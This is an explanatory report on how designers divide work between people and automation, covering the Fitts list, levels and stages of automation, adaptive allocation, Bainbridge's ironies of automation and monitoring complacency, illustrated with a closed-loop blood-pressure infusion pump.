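# Dividing work between people and computers: function allocation, the tasks automation leaves behind, and letting users correct a system's understanding

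## What does it mean to divide functions between people and computers?

Function allocation is the part of system design in which engineers decide what work people will do and what machines will do. It belongs to human factors, the field that studies how to design equipment and work around people's abilities and limits. It has mattered most in cockpits, power stations and control rooms, where dividing the work badly can kill people. Researchers in human-computer interaction, who study how people use software, now face the same problem in cars, hospitals and offices. Designers seldom automate a whole job, so people do the rest, and they usually also have to cope when the automated parts fail.

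Suppose a patient in intensive care has dangerously low blood pressure after surgery. A pump feeds a drug into a vein to raise the pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too little of the drug starves the organs of blood, and too much can cut off the flow to the fingers and gut. Throughout the infusion, someone or something must monitor the pressure, interpret the readings, decide on a rate and deliver the drug at that rate. A nurse does nearly all of this with a simple pump, but a closed-loop device can do it alone. *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes such devices as having sensors that measure something in the patient's body, an algorithm that compares the measurement with its target, and actuators (here, the pump) that adjust the delivery. The FDA expects these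 devices to reduce mental overload and human error in medical care.

### Functions, tasks and what is left over

A function is something a system must get done, whoever or whatever does it, such as monitoring, interpreting, deciding or delivering. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, uses the word in much this sense in its *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012), and notes that engineers often describe a safety function without mentioning particular equipment or how much of the work a person does. A function can also contain smaller functions. Keeping a reactor safe requires removing its heat, which may require feeding coolant in and bleeding it out, which depends on a single relief valve. Similarly, keeping the patient alive requires holding the blood pressure up, which requires delivering the drug, which requires noticing an air bubble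 in the line.

A task is smaller than a function. In the NRC model, it is a group of activities that have a common purpose and often occur close together in time. Designers assign functions to people or to automation before they break the people's share into tasks, and then they group the tasks into jobs. If interpreting the readings falls to the nurse, her tasks might include checking the sensor's reading against a cuff on the patient's arm and looking for blood in the wound drain. If it falls to software, her job description no longer includes those tasks, but somebody still needs to notice the blood.

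*Automation*, a textbook chapter by Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), uses "automation" to mean technology that performs all or part of a task on a person's behalf. It also gives an older, broader definition that covers any function a person once carried out or conceivably could. Under the broader definition, a thermostat and a language model that finishes a sentence are both automation.

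Function allocation means deciding which functions a person performs, which a computer performs and which they share. The drilling industry's glossary, the IADC Lexicon, also has an entry for *Allocation of Functions*, with nearly the same definition, taken from an international ergonomics standard. Early designers worked from the Fitts list, named after the psychologist Paul Fitts, which sets out what people do better and what machines do better.

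People and computers can share a function in several ways. The NRC model describes shared operation, in which the computer handles some parts of a function and a person handles others. For example, the pump keeps the flow steady while the nurse sets the rate. Under operation by consent, the computer takes control when a person directs it to, and the person monitors it closely. Under operation by exception, the computer runs the function by itself until a predefined situation, such as pressure staying low even at the pump's maximum rate, requires a person to intervene.

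However functions are divided, some work remains for people, which this report calls residual tasks. These include both the tasks the computer never took on and the new ones that automation creates. A nurse with a closed-loop pump no longer adjusts the rate every few minutes. Instead, she checks that the sensor is sound, responds to alarms, judges whether the device is behaving as it should, and resumes the dosing herself if it is not, which researchers call a take-over. Half of these tasks did not exist when she had a simple pump, and nobody chose them because they suited her. As Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta point out, when designers automate everything they can, they leave the user with whatever was too hard or too expensive to automate. Bainbridge (1983) made a famous argument about the ironies that result.

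The NRC advises in its guidance that when a pump failure requires a response within seconds, the function should probably be automated, because operators are unlikely to recognise the failure and respond in time. In the same passage, it adds that control functions often need overlapping responsibilities, with personnel monitoring the automatic systems and keeping supervisory control over them. A designer who follows both pieces of advice can give a person the job of supervising a machine at a task that the person is too slow to do.

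The same vocabulary applies easily to newer work. In the slides *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About Advanced Forms…*, Kelly Dickerson of the NRC divides a data analysis between a person and an AI system. The AI writes the Python code, searches the internet for possible approaches, catches syntax errors and improves the code iteratively. The person sets the analytical strategy, evaluates the code and its outputs, works out how to verify them, and understands what the results mean. Most of the person's tasks involve judging what the AI produced.

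### Four stages

"Automating the infusion" could mean several different things. Most researchers tell them apart using a scheme that the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens and the engineer Thomas Sheridan published in 2000. They started from a simple model of how a person handles information, from sensing to acting, and matched each step with a type of function a machine could perform.

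In the first stage, gathering information, the system senses and records data. For the infusion, a sensor in the artery measures pressure, and software may highlight a falling trace or move the sickest patient to the top of the nurse's screen. In the second stage, analysing information, the system draws inferences from the data. The software combines pressure, heart rate and blood tests, predicts the pressure ten minutes ahead, or identifies probable bleeding. In the third stage, the system chooses an action, here a new rate for the drug. In the fourth, it carries out the action by speeding up the pump's motor.

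Analysis and choice can look alike on a screen. "The pressure will fall below 60 within ten minutes" is an inference, and events will show whether it was right. "Raise the rate by a fifth" depends on that inference and also on costs and values. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta explain that a system that selects actions must rely on assumptions, stated or not, about how bad each outcome would be. A recommended rate implies a trade-off between the danger of low pressure and the danger to the patient's fingers, even if no programmer wrote that trade-off down explicitly.

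### Ten levels

Stages describe which step the computer performs, and levels describe how much of that step it performs without the person. The usual scale of levels goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a technical report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The middle column below follows the wording of the later version that Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta reproduce, and the right-hand column applies it to choosing a drug rate.

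| Level | What the computer does | In the infusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | The nurse works out the rate alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The screen lists every rate that the protocol allows |
| 3 | Narrows the options down | The screen lists two or three rates |
| 4 | Suggests one action | The screen proposes one rate, and the nurse enters it or another |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The pump changes the rate once the nurse presses "accept" |
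| 6 | Allows a set time for a veto, then acts | The pump changes the rate after a minute unless the nurse cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The pump changes the rate and posts a message |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The nurse learns of the change if she opens the log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The software selects which changes to report |
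| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The pump changes the rate, and the nurse has no say |

The step from level 5 to level 6 is larger than it looks because it changes what happens when the nurse doesn't respond. If she is too busy with another patient to consider a proposed dose change, a level 5 pump leaves the dose as it was, while a level 6 pump changes it. From level 7 to level 9, the pump makes the same adjustments at the same times, so this part of the scale measures only how much the pump reports to the nurse.

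Sheridan has since tried to limit what people read into the numbers. In his later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* he explains that he and Verplank wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and that the report never set out to guide design. Canellas and Haga (2020) quote him making the same point in 2018, when he also singled out the US road-safety regulator's categories for automated vehicles as levels that do not suit their context. The warnings have not dislodged the scale. When NRC staff reviewed 123 works on function allocation, in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role…* (2025), they found that 112 discussed frameworks based on levels, and that most of the qualitative ones descended from the 1978 scale or the 2000 scheme. (They left out research on driving, where other frameworks are more common.)

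Shneiderman (2020), a computer scientist, objects to using a single scale, on which more automation always means less human control. He proposes separate scales for automation and human control, and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both. The infusion example suggests he has a point. A pump might adjust its rate every minute while the nurse sets the target pressure, sees the reason for each change and can stop the device with one button. Its rate changes would put it at level 7. A pump with a fixed target and a hard-to-find stop command could also be at level 7, even though it gives the nurse less control.

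### Stage and level vary separately

A system can have a high level of automation at one stage and a low level at the next. Suppose software monitors a patient and diagnoses internal bleeding without anyone's help. The doctor may still choose the treatment herself, deciding on a blood transfusion instead of more of the drug and leaving the pump alone. Or the doctor may make the diagnosis unaided and type it in, and the software then selects a rate and starts the pump.

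A description of an automated system therefore needs an entry for each stage, because a single number hides the differences between them. The ten levels best fit the choice of an action. "Offers a complete set of options" has no obvious meaning for a pressure sensor, which needs its own scale. Having separate stages can also make two systems hard to compare. If one pump has more automation than another at every stage, it has more automation overall, and researchers rank such cases by "degree of automation". But if one device diagnoses automatically and leaves the treatment to the doctor, while another helps a little with both, there is no common unit for deciding which is more automated.

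### What the system takes to be true

Stages and levels describe who does what, but not the information the computer uses to do its share. A closed-loop pump acts on stored values for the current pressure, the target pressure, and how far it may change the rate. These values make up the system's understanding, which means what the system represents about the state of the world, the user's wishes, and its own functions and permissions. The term doesn't imply comprehension, and it covers both a number in a settings file and whatever a language model has inferred from a conversation.

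Each of the three parts can be wrong while the other two are right. The system's information about the state of the world is wrong, for example, when a porter raises a patient's bed by 20 centimetres but the pressure sensor stays clamped to its pole at the old height. The extra column of fluid in the tube makes the sensor read about 15 millimetres of mercury too high. Although no equipment has failed and the algorithm is working as its designers intended, the software treats the false reading as a healthy pressure and cuts the drug, so the patient's real pressure falls.

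Even with the bed and sensor level again, the device could still have a target the user doesn't want. The pump holds blood pressure precisely at its default target of 65 all night, but the doctor wants 80 because this patient has had high blood pressure for years and her kidneys are used to it.

Finally, the device may have a false record of its own functions and permissions. On this ward, the pump is allowed to make small changes by itself, but a doctor must approve any large one. The pump came from another ward, where staff had switched off the approval step, so when the patient's blood pressure falls, it doubles the rate without approval. The reading and target are correct, and the new rate may even be the one the doctor would have picked. But a request for approval would have made her ask why the patient needed twice the drug, and she might have found the bleeding an hour earlier.

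The three parts of the system's understanding affect the work at different points. Errors about the world arise while the system gathers and analyses information. Errors about the user's wishes cause harm when the system chooses an action, because that choice depends on how good or bad each outcome would be. The record of functions and permissions sets the level of automation at each stage. It is the system's stored copy of the designers' allocation of functions, or of someone's later change to it.

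They also need different repairs, and a nurse who sees only the drug rate cannot tell which one to make. If the bed has been raised, she can turn the rate up by hand, but as long as the loop is running, the software will register an even higher pressure and turn the rate back down. To help the patient, she has to find out that the reading is false and move the sensor.

The hospital will hold her and the doctor answerable for what goes into the patient's vein, no matter which stages the computer runs or at what level of automation. If people remain responsible for the computer's mistakes, what must they be able to see and change?

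## How do designers decide which functions to automate?

Designers tend to consider what machines can do first, and what people need in order to take responsibility for the results later. In the process described in *Function Allocation* (2025), a conference paper from Idaho National Laboratory, designers first ask whether complete automation is mandatory, perhaps for safety reasons, and whether it is achievable. If either answer is no, someone has to divide the work. For the infusion, both answers are no, because nothing obliges a hospital to automate all of it and a pump can't inspect a wound drain.

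Most methods then compare what people and machines can do. According to *Function allocation for humans and automation in the context of team dynamics*, designers usually weigh capabilities first and consider cost, regulation and workers' health and safety afterwards. Such comparisons go back to a plan for American air traffic control.

### The Fitts list

Henneman, Frick and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, looked for a general way to divide responsibility between people and machines before the country built a new system for directing aircraft. A short list in the third chapter is named after Paul Fitts, who edited the report. It is also called MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". The middle column below paraphrases the list's 11 statements, as reproduced in Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic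 Function Allocation Policies*, a report to NASA on airliner cockpits. The right-hand column applies them to the infusion.

| Better in 1951 | Ability | In the infusion |
|---|---|---|
| People | Detecting very faint light or sound | Seeing a slight leak where the line enters the vein |
| People | Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Noticing that the patient looks grey and clammy |
| People | Improvising and using flexible procedures | Keeping the drug flowing when a connector breaks |
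| People | Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what matters | Remembering a patient who bled after the same operation |
| People | Reasoning inductively | Suspecting bleeding from several weak signs |
| People | Exercising judgement | Weighing the kidneys against the fingers |
| Machines | Responding quickly, and applying force smoothly and precisely | Driving the pump's motor |
| Machines | Performing repetitive, routine tasks | Reading the pressure every second all night |
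| Machines | Storing information briefly and then erasing it | Holding the last minute of readings |
| Machines | Reasoning deductively, including calculation | Converting a flow rate into a dose per kilogram |
| Machines | Doing many different things at once | Running several pumps |

To use the list, a designer judges whether people or machines perform each function better and assigns it to the better performer. The 1951 report was more cautious than many of its readers. It warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do, and it recognised that technical feasibility, cost, training and maintaining skills might also matter. It also expressed doubt that people could monitor complex machines well enough to take over from them.

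The list is harder to apply than it looks. Changing the drug rate is repetitive, which favours the machine, but it also requires judgement, which favours the nurse. A designer can resolve this conflict by splitting the function, so that the pump makes small corrections to hold a target and a person chooses the target. But the list gives no guidance on where to split, which determines who does what. It also doesn't cover functions that people and machines perform equally well, or that neither performs well.

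### Leftover allocation

Under leftover allocation, designers automate every function that the technology can perform and assume that people will pick up the rest. Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, take the name from a 1982 textbook. Designers need to know only what machines can do, so they automate any function a machine can perform tolerably, even where a person would perform it better.

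Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, writes that the predominant view among engineers is to automate as much as possible, and that many control systems specialists see the person as a disturbance to design out. This approach can work very well in normal conditions. Johnson credits it with better fuel efficiency and more accurate navigation in modern airliners, where computers perform almost every function as long as nothing unusual happens.

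The pilots have an odder mix of tasks. They must notice and deal with anything abnormal in or around the aircraft, and retype air traffic controllers' instructions in a format that the flight computer accepts. The only thing these tasks have in common is that the computer can't do them. Johnson calls such an allocation incoherent, because the pilots' tasks are scattered across the work and their overall role becomes unclear.

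Leftover allocation also separates authority from responsibility. Authority means having the means to perform a function, and responsibility means answering for the outcome to an employer or a court. The flight computer has authority over the aircraft's path, but the pilots remain responsible for it, so they must either keep checking the computer's work or trust it without good grounds. Feigh and Pritchett point out that designers hold machines to a lower standard than human colleagues. A manager assigning a function to a person asks whether that person can answer for the result, but designers often give a machine a function merely because it can perform it in the expected conditions.

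### Comparing costs

Another approach is to give each function to whoever performs it most cheaply, after allowing for mistakes. In a simple version, a function comes up *N* times a year. A person's time costs *c* on each occasion, and a mistake costs *L*. The person makes a mistake with probability *h* and the machine with probability *m*, and the machine costs *K* a year to own and run. The designer should automate if

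*K* + *N* × *m* × *L* < *N* × (*c* + *h* × *L*).

Suppose, with invented figures, that nurses on a ward change drug rates 20,000 times a year. Each change takes $2 of a nurse's time. One in 1,000 is a mistake, and a mistake costs $500 on average. The nurses' time and mistakes together cost $50,000 a year. Closed-loop pumps cost $30,000 a year and make half as many mistakes, for a total of $35,000, so the hospital should buy the pumps.

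But the formula leaves out the residual tasks. If checking the pumps and answering their alarms takes half the time nurses used to spend changing rates, it adds $20,000, and the pumps cost more than having nurses change the rates. A designer could add a term for supervision but would have to estimate it before anyone had used the system. The value of a nurse's time also varies through the night, since two minutes matter far more when the patient in the next bed has stopped breathing than when the ward is quiet.

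### Skills, rules, knowledge and uncertainty

Cummings wanted a scheme that engineers with no training in psychology could understand. She took three kinds of behaviour from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen and added a fourth, expertise. Skill-based behaviour is practised and almost automatic, such as holding an aircraft level. Rule-based behaviour means recognising a situation and following the procedure for it, as when a pilot sees a warning light and finds the right page of the manual. Knowledge-based behaviour uses a mental model, a person's internal picture of how something works, to plan for a situation that no procedure quite covers. Expertise comes only from using knowledge under very different conditions. By her account, a pilot who has dealt with many system failures is more of an expert than one who has flown as many hours without any.

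The designer asks which kind of behaviour a function requires, how much uncertainty surrounds it and how reliable the sensors are. Skill-based work is the best candidate for automation if sensors can accurately detect the state of the world and any error. Rule-based work is a possible candidate if the rules are well established and tested. For knowledge-based work, Cummings would use software to organise and filter the data. She would leave work that requires expertise to people, with help from automation. Greater uncertainty strengthens the case for giving a function to people, even if the function is simple. She uses these criteria to explain why autopilots flew aircraft in 2014 while surgeons still guided surgical robots by hand. The robots lacked sensors reliable enough to correct their own movements.

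Under this scheme, holding the patient's pressure at its target is a skill, so it goes to the pump. Calling a doctor when the dose passes a limit follows a rule, so software could do that too. Working out why the patient suddenly needs twice as much drug takes knowledge. The raised bed shows why Cummings puts so much weight on sensors. Holding the pressure steady is among the easiest functions to automate, but the pump still fails at it because the pressure reading is false.

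Her view of what computers cannot do is now badly out of date. She thought they could not yet do knowledge-based reasoning, and described a program that recognised cats in unlabelled pictures with 15.8 per cent accuracy as a recent breakthrough. Today's AI systems recognise images far more accurately and do a great deal of knowledge-based work. In *The generative paradox*, Trifonov and Levit (2026) describe AI that generates complete explanations, proofs, computer code and lesson materials. A designer applying her scheme now would automate much further up it, and would decide where to stop mainly by using the questions about uncertainty and sensors.

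### Moving functions during the work

All these methods fix the division before the work starts. Chu and Rouse (1979), in *Adaptive Allocation of Decisionmaking Responsibility between Human and Computer in Multitask Situations*, considered cases in which a person and a computer can make the same decisions. They suggested that the computer take over decisions when the person's workload becomes excessive and hand them back when it becomes acceptable. They used queueing theory (the mathematics of waiting lines) and a threshold for turning the computer on to work out when to switch.

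Queueing theory shows why a fixed division of work can fail someone who copes well on average. Suppose tasks reach a nurse at random, vary randomly in length, and keep her busy for a fraction *r* of her time. In the standard model, the average number of tasks waiting or under way is *r*/(1 − *r*). That is three tasks if she is busy 75 per cent of the time, and nine if she is busy 90 per cent of the time. Because a modest rise in demand can triple the backlog, help is most useful in short bursts when she is busiest.

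How many tasks should be waiting before the computer steps in depends on what else the person is doing. A pilot flying by hand has little attention to spare, so a designer might have the computer step in as soon as one task is waiting. With the autopilot on, the designer might have it wait until there are three. The person keeps most decisions in quiet periods and fewer in busy ones, but now also has to keep track of who is doing what.

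Chu and Rouse's idea grew into a field called adaptive automation. In *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013) trace the field's history, including a US Navy programme that paid for many of the experiments. They report that adaptive systems partly relieve uneven workload, over-reliance on automation and the loss of situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next).

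It is still hard to know when someone needs help. Pilots in a highly automated cockpit mostly watch, so there is little behaviour to judge them by. Some researchers therefore train software to estimate a person's state from brain, heart and eye signals. If the estimate is wrong, the help arrives at a bad moment and adds to the person's workload. Designers must also decide whether the person or the computer reallocates tasks. Leaving it to the computer takes away the person's control over the division of work, but otherwise she has to do it when she is busiest. Feigh and Pritchett add that each reallocation makes the work less predictable for the people doing it.

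### Checking the job that results

Feigh and Pritchett set out five requirements that any allocation should meet, however the designer arrived at it, but they offer no formula for choosing one.

Every person and machine must be able to perform each function it is given, including functions that designers forget to count, such as monitoring. Each must also be able to handle all its functions together under realistic conditions. Designers must therefore plan for peak workload, because the average hides moments of overload. When an air traffic controller reroutes an airliner, for example, the crew may have to reprogram the flight computer, talk to the controller and find new charts at the same time, although they had almost nothing to do ten minutes earlier.

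An allocation must also require only a reasonable amount of teamwork. Dividing work adds coordination work, because someone has to hand tasks over, wait and keep the others informed. Automation tends to interrupt you even when you are busy, whereas a human colleague can usually see that you are busy and hold a question for a minute.

The allocation also has to suit the way the work unfolds over time. Suppose a pilot steers by hand while the computer controls the throttle. Speed and pitch (the angle of the aircraft's nose) depend on each other, so the pilot has to correct the pitch every time the computer changes the speed. This conflict may appear only in a simulator or in flight, because the two functions look separate on paper. In simulated descents and approaches, Johnson counts how often the automation interrupts pilots and how many checks they make only because they are responsible for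 functions that the computer controls.

Feigh and Pritchett want designers to choose the allocation deliberately, before they build the technology. Once a company has paid for a working system, changing who does what can be so expensive that the company instead tries to compensate for a poor allocation with training and procedures.

### Three jobs for one nurse

The Fitts list, leftover allocation, and Feigh and Pritchett's requirements lead to different jobs for the infusion. The last column shows just one example of an allocation that could meet the requirements.

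| | Fitts list, as of 1951 | Leftover allocation | The five requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the rate | The pump makes small corrections, and the nurse decides on large changes | The pump makes every change | The pump makes changes within the doctor's limits, and a person approves larger ones |
| Finding out why the pressure is falling | The nurse | The software as far as it can, then the nurse | The nurse and doctor, using a display of recent pressures and doses |
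| The rest of the nurse's job | Examining the patient, recalling similar cases, improvising | Changing syringes, levelling the sensor, typing in orders, answering alarms | Examining the patient, levelling the sensor, reviewing the dose at set times |
| When the pump reaches its maximum rate | The nurse improvises | An alarm sounds and the nurse takes over | The nurse has had an earlier warning, and the ward has enough staff to respond |

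The job in the first column suits the nurse's abilities, but the list covers functions one at a time, so it doesn't show how many patients she can look after or what happens when two of them deteriorate at once. The job in the second column may be easy on an uneventful night, but if an alarm sounds, she has to take over a patient whose last 40 dose changes she didn't make and find the cause while the pressure is still falling.

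The third job costs more because it requires an early warning, a useful display and perhaps another nurse. The five requirements leave the designer a lot of freedom. A nurse with one patient and a simple pump might meet them all, while the closed-loop system in the table might not if the nurse had four patients.

The first two columns are also becoming more alike. If software gets better than a nurse at spotting internal bleeding from the pressure trace, then under the Fitts list, that function goes to the software too. Each such improvement removes something the nurse does well from the left-hand column, so her remaining work increasingly resembles the leftover job.

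### Are people and machines comparable?

The Fitts list was already in dispute in 1963, when Nehemiah Jordan quoted two colleagues who had found that ten years of research had produced no adequate method for allocating functions. Jordan accepted every fact in the list but blamed this failure on its comparison of people with machines. He argued that engineers can make the comparison only if they describe a person's work in terms that fit machines, and once they can do that, they can in principle build a machine to do the work. The comparison therefore always leads towards removing the person. Jordan saw people and machines as complementary, since people are flexible but inconsistent while machines are consistent but inflexible.

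Fitts himself had already disowned the list in 1962, when he wrote that he had fallen into "the trap of trying to make a list" and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". He had also noticed something close to Jordan's paradox. If psychologists understood how a person performs a function, he reasoned, they would have a mathematical model from which engineers could build a machine to do the same. By this reasoning, any function that machines could not perform was one that psychologists did not understand.

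Both men assumed that engineers must be able to describe a function before a machine can perform it. Machine learning has removed that condition. Because a language model learns from examples, it can write a proof even though nobody has worked out how mathematicians find proofs. Jordan's contrast between flexible people and consistent machines has also blurred. The same model can write programs and lesson plans, which makes it flexible by 1963 standards, but it may answer the same question differently on two occasions.

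Methods like the Fitts list assume that a machine can replace a person at one function and leave everything else as it was. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that this never happens, whichever of the two is better at the function, because automation transforms the way people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Asking who does what therefore misses the main effect, and they would have designers ask how people and automation can get along together.

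There is good evidence that automating one task changes the rest of the work. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, describe a 1996 study in which Cook and Woods watched anaesthetic teams adapt to a new system for monitoring patients on heart-lung bypass. The system collected the readings, including blood pressure, but before every operation technicians had to plug in the cables, label each channel, set the sensors to zero, assign the channels to a particular window and bring up that window, which the staff came to call the "normal" screen.

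Cummings gives a simpler example from mining, where driverless trucks followed their routes so exactly that they wore ruts in the road. The ruts made the road harder for human drivers to use, so programmers had to add some variation to the trucks' paths. Automation replaced the trucks' drivers and also changed other people's work.

Hollnagel and Dekker go further than the evidence requires when they argue that people and machines have always been compared on technological premises. They say these premises treat human variability as a fault, even though it fills the gap between the work designers imagine and the work people actually do. This is a fair complaint about much of engineering, but it is less fair to the list, because six of its 11 statements give people the advantage, including at improvisation and judgement.

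The strongest reply has come from Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou, of Delft University of Technology. They treat the list as a scientific theory of how designers divide work, not a method for dividing it. They say it captures the most important regularity of automation: designers automate where a machine outperforms a person, and automating makes no sense otherwise. They observe that in existing systems, computers mostly gathered data and ran automatic controls, while people diagnosed, planned and decided, much as the list predicts. They say the list's critics give no explicit answer on whether to automate a given function, and make claims too vague to refute.

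That last point is a weakness in the critics' case. An engineer who has to decide whether a pump may double the dose by itself gets little help from advice to make people and machines get along. Feigh and Pritchett's requirements give some of the missing help, because the two accept that someone must allocate functions and then test the job that results. But De Winter and Dodou's defence also has a weakness, because if the list only describes what designers do, it gives nobody a reason to do the same. Both sides can then be right, since the list might predict which functions designers will automate while the critics predict what will happen to the remaining work.

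Much of the list has also become outdated since De Winter and Dodou defended it. They conceded that machines had caught up with people on some of its 11 statements, but expected people in highly automated systems to go on perceiving patterns, reasoning inductively and improvising. AI systems now do a good deal of the first two. The rule of automating whatever machines do better still holds, but it no longer explains why people keep the functions they do. In the data analysis that Dickerson divides between a person and an AI system, the AI writes the code and the person evaluates it. The person may or may not be the better judge of code, but someone has to answer for the analysis, and none of the 11 statements mentions responsibility.

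### Enjoyment and skill

In 1973 the economist Herbert Simon asked whether organisations should deliberately give up some efficiency to make work more rewarding. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) put a version of his question to 800 people. Each participant played a manager assigning projects to either a human worker or an AI system. Participants saw how accurate each was likely to be, and how much the worker would enjoy the project compared with the other task available. In the first experiment, 200 people made these choices without being told the stakes. In the second, 600 people also learned whether the stakes were low, medium or high.

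The researchers modelled the probability of choosing the human as

P(human) = σ(*a* + *b* × accuracy difference + *e* × enjoyment),

where the accuracy difference is the human's accuracy minus the AI's, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Dividing *b* by *e* gives an exchange rate, the number of points of enjoyment that offset one point of accuracy. In the first experiment it was about 3.5. If the AI was 10 points more accurate, the worker had to enjoy the project by roughly 35 extra points to make up for it. Dislike counted for more than pleasure, since about 3.0 points of dislike balanced a point of accuracy, compared with 4.1 points of enjoyment.

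Enjoyment counted for less when the stakes were higher. Offsetting one point of accuracy took 3.0 points of enjoyment when the stakes were low, 4.0 when they were medium and 6.1 when they were high. A drug infusion would surely count as high stakes, so if a pump were 10 points more accurate than a nurse, the work would go to the nurse only if the nurse's enjoyment of it exceeded about 61 points.

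These results fit De Winter and Dodou's claim that performance is the main reason for automating, though not necessarily the only one. However, the participants were online volunteers making imaginary decisions, and they had exact figures for accuracy and enjoyment, which real managers seldom have. Collins and colleagues note that AI could take over many of the tasks that people enjoy and leave them to check its output, which they may like less. A manager who considers enjoyment one project at a time could still leave workers with jobs that consist mostly of checking.

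Managers could also let a machine allocate the work. Collins and colleagues gave the same choices to 21 large language models. All of them gave accuracy more weight as the stakes rose, and 20 shifted further than people did. When the stakes were low, 17 models gave enjoyment more weight than people did. When the stakes were high, 11 gave it effectively no weight unless the two workers were equally accurate. A hospital that used such a model to assign work might get advice that gives weight to nurses' enjoyment of trivial tasks but almost none to their enjoyment of the most important ones.

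Trifonov and Levit propose judging an allocation partly by the skills it preserves. Under what they call developmental function allocation, a designer asks how the division of work will affect what people can later understand, challenge, recover from, adapt and teach. The 1951 report had mentioned the upkeep of skills as one consideration among many, but Trifonov and Levit make it a goal alongside performance. They also distinguish between kinds of delegation. A person may lose no skill she needs by handing over transcription or routine arithmetic, but handing over diagnosis may remove the practice that makes her good at it.

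Their method starts with choosing an act that people must stay able to perform. The AI withholds its answer until the person has attempted that act, and offers help based on what she gets wrong. Later, someone tests what she can do without the AI. They allow exceptions where safety or time comes first, or where the person lacks the basics and would only flounder.

This position paper reports no experiment of its own, and the studies it cites have mixed results. In a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues, students with unrestricted access to AI did better at mathematics while they had it and worse once they lost it, but a version with teacher-designed safeguards largely prevented the decline. Kestin and colleagues found that a carefully designed AI tutor helped physics students learn a good deal. AI assistance therefore does not always erode skill, and its effect largely depends on which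 part of the work it performs.

On the ward, the software might prompt the nurse to explain why she thinks the pressure is falling before it displays its own diagnosis. The hospital could also test her every few months in a simulator with the diagnosis switched off. But even a short delay at the bedside could harm the patient, and her practice would mostly benefit later patients. A hospital might reasonably show the diagnosis immediately during real infusions and withhold it only in training.

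## Which tasks does automation leave to people, and why are they hard?

Automation usually takes over the routine part of a job. The people who remain get less practice at the work but still have to cope when it goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Bainbridge explained why this is difficult. Her paper is mainly about process plants such as power stations, where operators in a control room keep temperatures and flows within limits. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to what one might expect. Her main example is that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on its human operator.

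### Removing the operator

Bainbridge's argument begins with designers who think people are unreliable and inefficient, and so try to remove them from the system. But designers make mistakes too, and Bainbridge considered these a major source of operating problems. She had no figures to support this because people who had collected the data were reluctant to publish it. Some errors get reported more readily than others, and investigators may disagree about where an error began. For example, an operator who turns the wrong valve is easy to identify, but the engineer who put two identical valves side by side may have left the company years earlier.

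The designer also can't automate every task, so the operator can be left with an arbitrary set of tasks and little support for doing them. The two main ones are monitoring the automatic system and taking over if it goes wrong. The operator either takes control herself or calls a more experienced supervisor. Taking control requires the manual skill to steady the process and enough understanding to find the fault. Calling the supervisor doesn't avoid the need for these skills, and he will have lost them too unless he has been practising.

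The 1951 air traffic report that contains the Fitts list had already advised that "great caution be exercised in assuming that men can successfully monitor complex automatic machines", but engineers remembered the list better than the report's warnings.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

The classic evidence on monitoring comes from Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist who studied vigilance in the 1940s. In his best-known test, people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular steps. Occasionally it made a double step, and they had to press a key when they saw one. The test lasted two hours, and people missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour.

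Bainbridge concluded from such studies that when very little happens, even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour. She called monitoring for unlikely faults "humanly impossible". That is a little too strong, since Mackworth's observers got worse but still noticed some signals. But a nurse on a 12-hour night shift has to keep watch for far longer than they did, and for something much rarer.

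The 1951 report drew on Mackworth's work and called monitoring "one of the worst kinds of work situations" for keeping someone alert. It recommended giving people active tasks and, as a rule, having machines monitor people. For example, equipment could stop a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways had long worked this way, with people keeping the trains moving and mostly automatic equipment guarding against collisions.

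Designers can use an alarm to monitor the system, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. As Bainbridge pointed out, an operator won't check automatic equipment carefully if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Managers have traditionally tried to make operators pay attention by having them keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Boredom is only part of the explanation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied forty people who had plenty to do. Complacency here means checking an automatic system too little to catch its failures. The participants used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For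 some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, participants for whom the routine's reliability stayed constant were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those for whom it changed. In a second experiment, where monitoring was the only task, participants detected the failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability changed.

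The second result suggests that complacency differs from the fading attention Mackworth measured. People could do the monitoring for half an hour, but they neglected it when they had other work to do. In a sense this was reasonable, because they had to do the steering themselves. A nurse with two patients will likewise attend to the one without an automatic pump. The experiment lasted only a couple of hours, though, and a person who uses a reliable device for years sees far fewer failures and so has less reason to keep checking.

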